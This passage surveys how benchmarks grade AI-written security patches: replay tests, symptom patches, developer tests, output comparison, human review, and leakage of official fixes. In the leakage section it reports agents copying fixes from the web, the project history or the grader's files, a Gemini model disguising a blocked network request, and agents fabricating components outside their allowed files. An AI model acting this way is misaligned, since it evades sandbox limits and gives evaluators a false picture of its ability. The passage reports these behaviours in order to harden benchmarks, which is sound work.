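One patch they caught was for RDKit, a chemistry library. Codex enlarged an array just before the point where data overflowed it. This protected that array, but other inputs carried the same bad values into other arrays. Incomplete guards of this kind were the most common fault Shen and colleagues found, accounting for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original PoC but failed a later security or behaviour check.

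Even this check misses some symptom patches, because fuzzing doesn't reach every path. Shen and colleagues read the Codex patches that had passed all of PatchBench's checks and found that about 7% left part of the cause unrepaired. The test also excludes any input that crashes the program even with the reference patch in place, so a patch can pass even if it leaves the same crashes unfixed as the reference patch.

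Official fixes would often set too low a standard for checking that an exploit no longer works. Iranmanesh and colleagues wrote their own exploits for 101 CVEs in C, C++ and Java projects. For 40 of these CVEs, at least one exploit still worked after the official fix. They treat these as candidate gaps because a project may not regard every one as part of the same flaw, but developers later closed 14 of them. Developers of the Java library plexus-utils repaired a flaw in 2016 and closed the remaining gap more than nine years later.

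Iranmanesh and colleagues attack each patch with a second agent instead of a fuzzer. This attacking agent first builds an exploit for the original flaw, and a patching agent blocks it. The attacking agent then looks for a different exploit of the same flaw in the patched program. If it finds one that works, the final patch must stop that exploit too. This can continue for up to four rounds. Unlike a fuzzer that relies on crashes, the attacking agent can also test flaws that don't crash the program.

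With Claude Haiku 4.5 both attacking and patching, the attacker defeated a patch in 41 of 101 runs (41%), each time after the patch had blocked the original exploit. Later patches were no safer. The attacker succeeded in about half of the 15 runs that reached a third round of attacks, and in four runs it was still finding new exploits when the rounds ran out. The 41% is an upper limit because the system rejected only exact repeats, so some "new" exploits may have been slight variations on old ones. Haiku is also a small model, and a stronger one might have written better patches from the start or found more ways around them.

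The final patches were then graded with exploits that neither agent had seen, so that a patch could not score just by blocking a known input. Of the unseen exploits that the official fixes block, patches written in one pass stopped an average of 78% per CVE, compared with 85% for patches that had gone through the attacks. Some of these exploits still worked even against patches that had survived the attacks.

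### What reviewers find in patches that passed

The most direct way to measure what replay misses is to read the patches that pass it. Zheng and colleagues did this for three repair tools on 101 memory flaws from ARVO, using only the original PoC as the automatic test:

| Tool | Passed the replay | Not incorrect on review | Equivalent to the developers' repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMechanic | 51 | 34 | 17 |
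| PatchAgent | 36 | 23 | 5 |
| San2Patch | 45 | 17 | 4 |

Of the 132 patches that passed, 74 (56%) were not incorrect and only 26 (20%) did the same as the developers' repair. "Not incorrect" is a generous category because it includes patches that stop the reported memory error but leave related problems that the developers also repaired, and some that silently mishandle malformed input. One faulty guard contained a memory address copied from the recorded crash, so it offers no protection if the program uses a different address on its next run.

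All three tools produced these figures with Gemini 2.5 Flash from June 2025, and a current model would probably do better. CodeMechanic only inserts a check that ends the program before the bad memory access, to protect users until the developers have written a proper fix. Zheng and colleagues were comparing their own tool with its competitors, so the overall share of bad patches is better evidence than the ranking.

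Wang, Basque and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and much stricter automatic tests. They ran Codex and Kumushi on 178 flaws in C and C++ projects. Each patch had to stop the PoC, pass the project's own tests, and withstand every crashing input that a fuzzer could derive from the PoC in 12 hours. Three reviewers then examined each surviving patch without knowing which tool had written it:

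| | Codex | Kumushi |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the PoC and the project's tests | 174 | 175 |
| Rejected after 12 hours of fuzzing | 21 | 23 |
| Symptom patch according to reviewers | 34 | 23 |
| Root cause repaired according to reviewers | 119 | 129 |

For Codex, the reviewers caught more bad patches than the fuzzer had. Across both tools, they judged 57 of 305 patches (19%) to be symptom patches, although these had passed every check. Twenty of the 57 were guards at the crash point, like the one in mruby. The verdicts are open to dispute, since the reviewers were graduate students with experience in security research, and any two of them agreed on 81% of the Codex patches and 86% of the Kumushi patches. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

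Wang, Basque and colleagues conclude that replay tests are "complete but not sound", meaning that every correct patch passes but some incorrect patches pass too. On this view, failing a replay proves that a patch is wrong, but passing one doesn't prove that it is correct.

Their remedy is to run the automatic tests first and have experts read whatever passes. They cite 16 minutes per patch, so one reviewer would need about 81 hours for the 305 patches, and they used three reviewers. That may be acceptable for a research paper, but it is too slow for a benchmark that people rerun with every new model.

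Some tools analyse the patched code without running it or using an exploit. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair, describes two ways to do this. One is to rerun a bug scanner and see whether the original warning has gone. The other is to specify a condition that the program must never violate and use a mathematical solver to check whether the patched code can still violate it. Both can cover paths that no exploit has tried. But the scanner's warning may disappear only because the patch has hidden the pattern it looks for, and the solver's result is reliable only if the condition was specified correctly.

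### When the test rejects a good fix

Replay tests accept every correct patch only if they are well made. The five overly strict security tests in giovannigatti's CVE-Bench rejected correct patches. This often happens because a flaw can be fixed safely in more than one way. Given a malformed file, a program may refuse it or process it safely, and a test that expects one particular error message will fail any patch that does something else. Shen and colleagues avoid this in their security check by accepting either response, as long as the sanitizer finds no error.

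A good patch can also fail because of how the harness adds a test. Le and colleagues give an example from the web framework Fiber. The agent repaired the cause of the flaw and then, as instructed, extended an existing test to cover the repair. The harness stores the developer's test as line-by-line edits to the same file. Because the agent had changed that file, the edits failed to apply, the test never ran, and the harness recorded a failed repair.

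Such collisions affected as many as 32% of the cases in one full run. They also penalise agents for writing tests, as a careful programmer would. Le and colleagues now restore the affected test files to their original state before adding the developer's test. They recommend that when a test cannot be added, benchmarks report this as an error in the benchmark, separately from tests that ran and failed.

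## How do benchmarks check that the software still behaves as it should?

A patch that stops every exploit may still break the program. To check for this, benchmarks can run the project's existing regression tests, run the developer's test that came with the official fix, compare the program's output with that of the officially fixed version, or have people read the patch. These checks are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, and the stronger ones take more work. SEC-bench and VulnRepairEval use none of them. PatchEval runs a project's tests only where the project supplies them, and *ExploreRepair* (2026) counts 176 tasks with both an exploit test and a test suite among the 230 that can run.

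### Existing regression tests

Regression tests catch obvious breakage, such as a patch that makes a server refuse every upload. They seldom cover unusual inputs similar to those that trigger a vulnerability, partly because a good test of such inputs might have exposed the flaw years earlier.

These tests can reveal little. When Claude Sonnet 4 worked on Le and colleagues' 62 Go cases, the regression tests passed in every case, including 19 in which the exploit still worked. Other test suites are harder to pass. The 11 agents that Shen and colleagues ran on PatchBench passed the projects' own tests on an average of 80% of tasks. One reason for the lower pass rate may be that PatchBench puts old flaws into newer code, whose test suite may already contain the test that the developers wrote for the original fix.

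The number of tests a benchmark runs also matters. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, examined 33 studies and benchmarks that assess patches, mostly for ordinary bugs. One of these studies, PatchDiff, took 877 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real projects. Running all the available developers' tests showed that 68 of the patches were wrong.

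A pass means little if the software that runs the tests is unreliable. Wu, Feng and colleagues describe an early setup for repairing PHP that used the patched PHP interpreter to help determine whether its own tests passed. Agents can also interfere with the tests, since four of the 13 benchmarks and datasets that Le and colleagues surveyed run the existing tests on the files as the agent left them. Correct patches can also fail. *ContraFix* (2026), a paper on a repair tool, reports PatchEval tasks in which the regression tests checked for outdated results or the software environment had changed.

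### The developer's test

A developer's test may check that the patch removes the cause of the vulnerability, that the repaired code still works correctly in cases the old tests don't cover, or that the patch follows the project's specification and design.

Le and colleagues illustrate this with bug GH-13094 in PHP. The function `range()` lists the values between two end points, such as the numbers from 1 to 5. The end points can be numbers, strings, or one of each. PHP gives every value a number for its type, and the faulty code added the end points' type numbers to check whether both were strings. But some other pairs, such as a decimal number and an array, have the same total. When given such a pair, PHP tried to read a value that wasn't a string as a string, and crashed.

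The PHP developers replaced the sum with a direct check for inputs that aren't strings. Le and colleagues compare this with a plausible, more defensive patch, which keeps the sum and adds a check just before PHP reads the text, stopping with an error if either value isn't a string. Both patches prevent the crash and pass all of PHP's old tests.

However, PHP is supposed to accept mixed end points. Given `range(9.9, '0')`, it should convert the string to a number and return a list of numbers. The official fix does this, while the defensive patch reports an error. The developer's test makes this call and checks the returned list, so the official fix passes and the defensive patch fails.

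According to the original bug report's title, `range(9.9, '0')` crashed PHP. The defensive patch therefore replaces a crash with an error message when the user should get a result. An exploit check can't detect this problem, because the crash is gone.

Le and colleagues ran three generations of Claude models on all 112 of their cases to see how often agents fall short in this way. They used the same open-source harness, OpenCode, each time and did not give the models the PoC.

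| Model | Exploit check passed | Regression tests passed | Developer's test passed | Cases that passed the exploit check but failed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 |

Opus 4.7 stopped the exploit in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches failed the developer's test. The gap between the exploit check and the developer's test was especially wide for C and C++, where Sonnet 4 stopped the exploit in 23 of 25 cases and passed the developer's test in 9. The models performed almost equally on the regression tests, with the oldest slightly ahead.

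Le and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that models are improving much faster at stopping exploits than at satisfying developers. From Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.7, the rate of stopping exploits rose by 12.5 percentage points, while the rate of passing the developer's test rose by 16.9. The conclusion holds only if improvement is measured by the relative drop in failures. Opus 4.7 had 56% fewer failures than Sonnet 4 on the exploit check, but only 30% fewer on the developer's test. The overall rates come from one run per model, so a difference of a few cases may be due to chance.

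Some of the 33 patches may be correct, because a developer's test may require something the agent couldn't have known. Wu, Feng and colleagues cite an inspection of 300 ordinary programming tasks in which 10% of the descriptions left out information a solver needed, including names and exact strings that the tests required. Le and colleagues accept that some developers' tests are too narrow and call the pass rate "a lower bound on real patch quality", but they don't say how many of the 33 patches are wrong. Opus 4.7 probably repaired between 61% and 90% of the cases.

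The developer's test covers nearly everything the exploit check covers. Across 734 results from all their experiments, Le and colleagues found only one patch that passed the developer's test but failed the exploit check. In *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, Pogorelec (2026) suggests that anyone considering buying a repair tool ask whether the advertised score includes tests the maintainers wrote.

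### Vul4Py requires two tests for every task

Vul4Py, released in August 2026, has 100 Python vulnerabilities. Bui and colleagues list 92 by CVE number and 8 by GitHub advisory. Each vulnerability comes with an exploit test and a functional test. The exploit test is the developer's test from the official fix, and it must fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the fixed one. The functional test is the rest of the project's test suite, which must pass on both versions. A patch has to pass both tests.

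Bui and colleagues used the benchmark to compare three kinds of repair system. OpenHands, Trae Agent and SWE-agent are general programming agents that could run the project and revise their work for up to 100 steps. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 received the vulnerable files in a single prompt and had to return a finished patch. APPATCH, a specialised tool, selects the code relevant to the flaw and prompts a model for patches without running the project. The agents and APPATCH used Claude Sonnet 4.

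| System | Exploit test passed | Both tests passed | Confirmed by hand | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (agent) | 51 | 43 | 41 | $1.32 |
| Trae Agent (agent) | 33 | 30 | 29 | $7.52 |
| SWE-agent (agent) | 27 | 24 | 22 | $1.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (prompted) | 5 | 5 | 4 | $0.05 |
| APPATCH (specialised tool) | 3 | 2 | 2 | $0.05 |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.03 |
| **Total** | **119** | **104** | **98** | |

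The same model repaired 41 vulnerabilities inside OpenHands and 4 when prompted directly. Bui and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' ability to run the tests, see what failed and try again. That is probably the main reason, but the agents also received the commands for validating a patch and instructions to pass both tests. They could therefore apparently check their work against the tests that would grade it, which they couldn't do in practice. APPATCH's score is weak evidence about specialised tools because its makers built it for C and C++ and Bui and colleagues had to adapt it. All the scores are low by current standards because Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025.

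Of the 15 patches that stopped the exploit but failed the functional test, 14 came from agents, which tend to make larger edits and so have more chances to break something else. Two authors then independently read the 104 patches that had passed both tests and accepted only those that did the same thing as the developers' official fix. They confirmed 98, or 94%. Each of the other six left out a condition that the official fix handles but neither test covers. Before discussing their disagreements, the two readers had an agreement score of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

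A benchmark whose automatic verdict is right 94% of the time would need little human checking. But in the C and C++ study by Wang, Basque and colleagues, reviewers judged that 19% of the patches that passed every automatic check were symptom patches. The hints in Vul4Py may explain part of the difference. Bui and colleagues told every system which files and lines the official fix had changed, which steers a model away from the most common kind of symptom patch, a guard in the wrong place. Agents that have to find where to make the fix themselves may well produce more bad patches that pass the automatic checks.

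The 94% also covers only the patches that passed. Bui and colleagues did not report checking whether any of the 15 rejected patches were correct repairs that failed a brittle test, so the rate of wrongful rejections is unknown.

### Comparing output with the fixed version

A test checks only the results that somebody wrote down. A tester who has the officially fixed program can instead run it and the agent's patched version on the same input and look for differences, with no need to write down the expected results. A fuzzer can supply as many inputs as time allows.

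Meta included a comparison of this kind in AutoPatchBench, which it released in April 2025. A patch must first stop the original crash and withstand ten minutes of fuzzing. The comparison then looks inside the running program:

1. It records the chain of function calls that leads to each patched function, in both the agent's version and the official one.
2. The agent may have patched a different function from the developers, so it looks for the closest function that both chains have in common.
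3. At the first function above that point, a debugger reads the arguments, the local variables and the value that the function returns.
4. If these differ between the two versions, the patch fails.

Some values change from run to run, so Meta runs each input three times and ignores whatever varies. It also ignores every field whose name contains "build" or "time" because these caused false alarms, but this rule would also exclude a field such as "timeout". If both versions run out of time, the patch passes. In some cases, the crashing input never reached the code that the developers had changed, so there was nothing to compare.

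Meta had security experts examine 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick, a model from early 2025, that had survived the fuzzing:

| | Comparison passed | Comparison failed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts accepted the patch | 5 | 0 |
| Experts rejected the patch | 7 | 32 |

The comparison removed 32 of the 39 bad patches, which saves a lot of reading, but 7 of the 12 patches it passed were still wrong. It rejected none of the good patches, but there were only five, too few to show that it rarely rejects good ones. A check that wrongly rejected 45% of good patches would still pass all five about once in twenty times ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$).

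Shen and colleagues think a function-level comparison may reject good patches, because two programs can behave identically while their internal values differ. For example, one patch might store how many bytes are left in a buffer, while another stores how many the program has used. The stored numbers differ, but both programs stop at the same point and produce the same file. PatchBench therefore compares the program's final outputs, such as decoded values, generated files or the result it returns to the caller.

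This is one of three conditions in what Shen and colleagues call semantic validation:

- No harmless input may set off the sanitizer in the agent's version.
- On each harmless input, the output must match that of the version with the reference patch.
- Every project test that passes on the reference version must also pass on the agent's version.

A harmless input here is one that causes no sanitizer error in either the vulnerable or the reference version. Many of these inputs come from the fuzzer that starts from the original PoC, so they run through the code a patch is likely to change.

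Matching outputs tell us little if the program rejects the inputs early. The chemistry library RDKit, for instance, expects files in a fixed format and returns the same failure code for almost any random input, so nearly every patch would match. Shen and colleagues wrap such inputs in the few bytes that the format requires, so that the program processes them. They still require only one harmless input with a comparable output per task, so the comparison could be weak on some tasks.

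Without the output comparison, the agents' success rates on PatchBench would have been 8.1 percentage points higher on average. Shen and colleagues read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found that none had properly repaired the flaw, so none of the failures was a false alarm. Fifteen changed code further along and left the original malfunction in place or altered normal results. The other three rejected valid inputs.

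Two patches by other agents show how a patch can pass the exploit check but break the program. In assimp, a library for 3D models, a loop skipped a face without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented an overflow but changed the number of faces in the result. In nDPI, which analyses network traffic, Buttercup avoided an overflow by deleting the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

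Comparing outputs can miss broken behaviour, as the PHP bug shows. Because `range(9.9, '0')` crashed the vulnerable version, PatchBench's rules would class it as an exploit, not a harmless input. A patch passes on an exploit if it either refuses the input or returns the correct result, so the defensive patch would pass here. The comparison would reveal the problem only if the patch also refused a valid input that hadn't crashed before. The developer's test does detect it. Output comparison is usually the stronger check, but it can't replace a test written by someone who knows what the function is for.

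PatchDiff, which compares patches with the official fix, provides similar evidence for ordinary bugs. Wu, Feng and colleagues report that it flagged 260 of the 877 patches as suspicious, and that the full set of developers' tests had missed 215 of these. The tests caught the other 45, as well as 23 wrong patches that PatchDiff had not flagged.

### Reading the patch

A person reading a patch can work out what the code is for and judge whether the patch makes sense, which no automatic check does. Reviewers can also notice that a patch breaks the software on inputs nobody has tried. Only this kind of manual review can measure how often patches pass every automatic check but are still wrong. Shen and colleagues cite a study of AI repair systems in which this was true of between 16% and 38% of the patches.

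But reviewers disagree, and they make mistakes. Wu, Feng and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches for ordinary bugs, with five developers judging each one. All five agreed on 118 patches (62%). In another study, researchers ran newly generated tests on 257 patches that earlier reviewers had labelled correct. The tests flagged 16 of them as incorrect. The reviewers had been wrong about ten of these, and the other six were false alarms.

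Human review works best combined with automatic checks, because a test can point the reviewer to an input worth examining, and the reviewer can judge whether the test is reasonable. Reviewers also need a definition of a correct patch. Vul4Py defined it as one that does the same as the developers' fix, so the review depended on that fix as much as the tests did.

### Is the official fix a good standard?

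The official fix may be incomplete. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe an example in plexus-utils, the Java library whose developers took more than nine years to finish a repair. Their first fix was meant to keep unpacked files inside a chosen folder. It checked whether each file's path began with the folder's path, but it compared the two letter by letter, so a neighbouring folder whose name started with the same letters also counted as inside. An agent that compared the folders properly would have written a better patch, but a benchmark that treated the first fix as the standard could have marked it wrong, because the two patches would have handled files bound for the neighbouring folder differently.

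The listed fix sometimes doesn't repair the vulnerability. The ARVO collection lists a commit to the graphics library Skia as the repair of a memory flaw, but Shen and colleagues found that it only changed how the fuzzer's input was interpreted, so the original PoC no longer triggered the crash. The commit passes the usual validation with the PoC, which is one reason they checked every reference patch by hand and removed unrelated changes.

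Even a sound and tidy official fix is only one way to solve the problem. In a study that Wu, Feng and colleagues cite, 45 of 177 correct patches differed in their code from the developers' version, and some changed a different part of the program. Tests can be biased towards the official solution. SWE-ABS, a project to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified, used the official fixes to write new tests, but had to revise or remove those for 53 of the 500 tasks after inspection showed that they depended on details of the official patch. *PatchEval-Verified*, a revised version of PatchEval's 230 runnable tasks, has new checks so that a valid repair does not have to follow the developers' strategy.

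How much this distorts the results depends on the quality of the reference. With hand-checked reference patches, Shen and colleagues found no false alarms among their 18 Codex patches. In PatchDiff, however, reviewers examined 77 of the patches that behaved differently from the official fix, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Often nobody had specified what the program should do with the input in question. Wu, Feng and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep such cases as a separate category, which seems better than counting every difference as a failure.

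Even so, there is no obvious replacement for the official fix, because some repairs must change behaviour. In mruby, for example, the compiler fix corrected the results of some programs that had run without crashing. The vulnerable version can't serve as the standard, since a patch that matched it everywhere would repair nothing. Old regression tests can also require the wrong behaviour if someone copied their expected results from the faulty program. Benchmarks therefore count only the tests that also pass on the fixed version, using the official fix to identify which changes in behaviour the developers intended.

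*ContraFix* recommends adding tests with valid inputs close to the limit of what the program should accept. Somebody has to decide where that limit lies, but the tests don't depend on a particular implementation.

A maintainer who receives an agent's patch for a newly found flaw has no official fix to compare it with. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one instead. This comparison doesn't distinguish intended changes from broken behaviour, so the maintainer has to review the differences and decide which are which.

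## What is the agent shown, and can it find or remember the official fix?

A model's score on the same set of vulnerabilities can change a lot depending on what the testers give it, such as a description of the flaw or the commands that build the program. The agent may also find the official fix on the web or in the project's history, or the model may have learned it during training. In either case, a correct patch is poor evidence that the agent could repair a new flaw that has no fix yet.

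### How much help the agent gets

Vul4Py identifies the lines the developers changed, PatchBench provides the exploit and a sanitizer report, and PatchEval describes the vulnerability in words. CWE-bench describes only the system and its threat model (who might attack it and how). Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also list ZeroDayBench, a set of 22 planted flaws with five levels of information.

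Le and colleagues measured the effect of such help in two experiments with Claude Sonnet 4. In one, they ran all 112 of their cases twice. One prompt included the scripts that build the project and run its regression tests. The other left them out, so the agent had to work out how to do both from the project's files.

| Language | Cases | Exploit check passed, without scripts | With scripts | Developer's test passed, without scripts | With scripts |
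|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++ | 25 | 72.0% | 92.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| Go | 62 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| Rust | 25 | 80.0% | 84.0% | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| All | 112 | 74.1% | 77.7% | 41.1% | 43.8% |

The scripts raised the C/C++ rate by 20 points and made little difference for Go and Rust. An agent can't test its patch unless it can build the program. Le and colleagues attribute the difference between languages to build commands, which are standard across nearly all Go and Rust projects but vary from one C or C++ project to the next.

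The 20 points come from only five cases, with one run per condition. Even if all five went from failure to success and none went the other way, chance could explain the result, since five coin tosses all land on the same side about once in 16 tries. The explanation makes sense and the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

In the other experiment, Le and colleagues showed the agent the PoC exploit, which they had otherwise withheld. The Go exploits are short, readable programs, and with them the share of Go patches that stopped the exploit rose from 69.4% to 95.2%. Most of the C/C++ exploits are input files, many of them binary, and the rate stayed at 92.0% when the agent was shown them. A readable exploit reveals which function goes wrong and how, whereas a binary file shows only that some input crashes the program. The C/C++ agents also had a sanitizer report to work from.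 But 23 of the 25 C/C++ cases passed without the exploit, so the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit.

Much of the gain in Go was superficial. Sixteen more patches stopped the exploit, but only four more passed the developer's test. An agent that has the exploit can keep editing until the exploit fails, which is what the grader checks. SEC-bench and PatchBench also give the agent the PoC they later use for grading, although PatchBench adds checks the agent hasn't seen.

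Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets, none of which controls the form in which it presents the exploit. They recommend that testers publish the exact prompt and list of tools, and report scores both with and without the exploit and the build scripts.

### Three descriptions of the same flaw

In his CVE-Bench of May 2026, giovannigatti changed the description of the flaw and kept everything else the same. In about half of its 20 vulnerabilities, which come from projects such as the image library Pillow and the network library urllib3, an attacker can smuggle something harmful into a command, a database query or a file path. Each model worked on each vulnerability three times, with a different description each time:

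- the full advisory, which sometimes names the file and the function at fault
- a report of what an attacker can do, without any location
- the file and function, with only a hint of what is wrong

He tested three OpenAI models and two Laguna models from the company Poolside, which makes 300 runs:

| Model | Full advisory (of 20) | Effect only (of 20) | Location only (of 20) | Total (of 60) | Runs that broke existing behaviour |
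|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 30 (50%) | 2 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 10 | 11 | 8 | 29 (48%) | 8 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10 | 10 | 6 | 26 (43%) | 4 |
| laguna-xs.2 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 (33%) | 6 |
| laguna-m.1 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 19 (32%) | 6 |

Together, the models repaired 49% of the flaws when given the full advisory, 39% when told only the effect, and 36% when told only the location. Every model did worse with the location alone than with the advisory. giovannigatti considers the location-only condition the most informative, because the model has to recognise dangerous code without being told what is dangerous about it. He writes that gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.4-nano declined least, with two fewer repairs each, but laguna-xs.2 also made only two fewer. He accepts that differences this small may be noise.

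His comparison of the two companies is also less certain than it looks. He reports that the OpenAI models beat the Laguna models in four statistically significant comparisons, but three OpenAI models and two Laguna models make six comparisons. The two missing ones both involve gpt-5.4-mini, the weakest OpenAI model. The test also treats each model's 60 runs as separate tasks, although they are 20 flaws repeated three times. He estimates that separating the models within one family would take about 700 tasks. gpt-5.5 cost about 12 times as much per run as gpt-5.4-mini, so on this evidence the cheaper model is better value.

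The restricted harness probably held some models back. gpt-5.5 averaged 19 tool calls per run, with a limit of 20 turns, and often ran out of turns before changing anything. In one run it worked out that the program needed to limit the number and size of the headers it accepts. On its last turn it added three settings for these limits, but nothing in the program used them. In 13 runs of one Laguna model and 9 of the other, the model called a command-line tool that didn't exist and kept trying after each error.

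giovannigatti concludes that no model reliably fixes real vulnerabilities. That is a fair summary of these five models with 20 turns and no command line. It is less informative about an agent with its usual tools, and he left out Anthropic's models because they cost too much.

He was most worried by incomplete patches that passed every test the agent could run. The JupyterHub patch that tightened the wrong exemption was one of several. Usually, the model edited the right code, ran the visible tests and stopped when they passed, with no sign that its patch was incomplete. The hidden security test then used a form of attack that the patch didn't cover. Four of the 20 vulnerabilities were not repaired by any model in any run.

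The five hidden tests that wrongly rejected valid fixes made up a quarter of the benchmark's security tests. Correcting them left the ranking unchanged, but only then were all four comparisons between the OpenAI and Laguna models statistically significant. The faulty tests therefore affected how well the results supported a claim about which company's models are better.

### Finding the fix during a run

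A disclosed vulnerability has a public fix, which an agent with enough access can look up. Le and colleagues describe three such cases from their runs of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In one test, the agent's web tools were left on, as they are by default. After reading the description of a flaw in a Go library, the agent made four web requests, the last of which opened the official fix. It then wrote a similar patch, which passed both the exploit check and the developer's test.

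In another, they left the project's history in the container. The bug report mentioned that an earlier bug had returned, so the agent looked up the developers' earlier fix and copied it almost line by line. Le and colleagues point out that a human developer would do the same. This hardly seems like cheating, but the patch doesn't show whether the agent could have worked out the repair itself.

The remaining case came from a flaw in the harness, which kept the agent's instructions and the grader's files in the same folder. The agent listed the folder, found the official patch and copied it word for word. In a full run, this flaw affected about 5% of cases.

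Studies of ordinary programming tasks can show how much such access changes a score, which three anecdotes can't. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, revised a benchmark of 731 tasks after a leading model had copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of the 351, or about two thirds. The other 114 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, enough to change a ranking.

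The project history has a smaller effect, which varies by model. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compares scores on the original SWE-Bench Pro with and without the changes that developers made after the task's starting point. Removing those changes lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.5% to 50.6% and GPT-5.4's by 3.3 points, but hardly affected several other models. The effect depended on how often a model happened to look through the history. When the prompt told two Qwen models to look through it, they scored 17 and 21 points higher than they did with the later changes removed.

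Vulnerability benchmarks are just as exposed. According to Le and colleagues' survey, SEC-bench and ARVO leave the full repository history in place, and SEC-bench's containers allow outgoing connections. None of the 13 benchmarks and datasets blocks the agent's internet access at the network level. Switching off a search tool isn't enough, because an agent with a command line can still download the project's latest version.

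In their own harness, Le and colleagues therefore combine several safeguards:

- They delete the project's history and replace it with a single commit that contains the vulnerable version.
- The agent can connect to its language model and to nothing else.
- It runs under a restricted user account that can't open the grader's files.

*BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark of wider programming tasks, has a milder rule for the history. It removes everything after the starting point but keeps the earlier changes, because a developer could read those too. This is closer to real work, but an agent could still find the answer in an older repair, as apparently happened with the bug that returned. A stricter rule is better if the testers want to know whether an agent can devise a repair rather than how useful it is in a real project.

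Dan and colleagues also block all of the agent's network connections except the one to its language model, and their runs show why a strict block is useful. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs. With the block in place, a Gemini model once disguised a request for outside code as traffic to the permitted address, but the block still refused it. Some agents that couldn't download a component made a fake one outside the files they were supposed to edit. Their patches passed in the agent's own container but failed when Dan and colleagues applied them to a clean copy of the project.

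### When the harness makes a good patch fail

Harness faults can also lower a score. For example, if an agent's permissions are too tight, it may be unable to install the packages the build needs.

Le and colleagues found a less obvious fault when some runs took far longer than the work required. Before each command, Claude Code asked a second, smaller model whether the command was safe. Their harness had no connection to that model, so Claude Code waited about two minutes each time before giving up and running the command anyway. At that rate, 15 commands would use up their usual 30-minute limit. They saw nothing unusual in the agent's log and found the cause only in the record of requests to the models. Large projects need more commands and would lose the most time, which would make the model look bad at them.

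Collisions between an agent's tests and the developer's test also occur outside Le and colleagues' harness. Dan and colleagues found the same kind of fault in 44 runs on the original SWE-Bench Pro, where Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 had edited a file that the hidden tests also needed to change.

Le and colleagues recommend that testers sort failures by cause and publish the breakdown. A single success rate counts failed builds, failed developer's tests, timeouts and broken harnesses all as patches that didn't work, though these are very different findings. They also advise testers to monitor the requests that a closed agent such as Claude Code sends to its models, since its makers may change how it works without notice.

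### Remembering the fix

Dan and colleagues note that their safeguards stop an agent from looking up a fix during the test, but can't remove one that the model learned in training. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to estimate how much of it overlaps with a benchmark. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) compared six benchmarks of ordinary bugs with The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. The Stack v2 contained between 62% and 79% of the official fixes, depending on the benchmark.

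Recent models seem to gain little on ordinary bugs from having already seen the fixes. Wu, He and colleagues estimated which fixes each model had probably seen and recalculated its score without those tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a 2023 model lost 42.5% of its success rate, while the newest models of 2025 lost about 5%. Even that small loss may not be entirely due to memory, because the remaining tasks were harder. For the Claude 4 models, tasks that would take a person one to four hours made up 8% of the full set and 14% of the remaining tasks.

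Shen and colleagues checked whether patches for vulnerabilities were remembered fixes. They needed to measure how closely a patch resembles the official one, and comparing the text directly doesn't work well. For example, in OpenEXR, an image library, Codex added the same check as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value. But it also wrote a comment, worded the error message differently and changed a loop elsewhere, so much of the text didn't match.

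Their measure, DiffBLEU, adds up four kinds of similarity, each between 0 and 1:

$$\text{DiffBLEU} = 0.3\,\text{BLEU}(\Delta_r,\Delta_c) + 0.3\,\text{BLEU}_w(\Delta_r,\Delta_c) + 0.2\,\text{Match}_{ast}(C_r,C_c) + 0.2\,\text{Match}_{df}(C_r,C_c)$$

Here $\Delta_r$ is the official patch and $\Delta_c$ the agent's, while $C_r$ and $C_c$ are the pieces of code around them that affect what the changed lines do. The terms measure the following:

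- $\text{BLEU}$, a measure that comes from machine translation, is based on how many short sequences of words and symbols in the agent's patch also occur in the official one.
- $\text{BLEU}_w$ does the same but gives more weight to the programming language's own keywords, such as "if" and "return".
- $\text{Match}_{ast}$ compares grammatical structure. A program can be drawn as a tree in which, for instance, a condition branches into the two things it compares, and this term is the share of branches that match.
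- $\text{Match}_{df}$ compares how data moves, meaning which lines set a value and which lines then use it.

Before comparing the wording, DiffBLEU removes comments and replaces numbers and messages with placeholders. It also keeps added lines separate from deleted ones, because adding a check and removing it are opposite changes.

Shen and colleagues count a patch as probably memorised if its DiffBLEU score is above 0.75. The two wording terms add up to at most 0.6, so a patch can't pass the threshold on wording alone. To choose the threshold, they had three researchers judge 100 patches written by Kimi K2.6, and they then tested it on 100 new patches. The researchers considered every patch above the threshold very similar to the official fix, along with 1.1% of those below it. DiffBLEU is therefore a good measure of resemblance, but the researchers did not judge whether the model had remembered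 anything.

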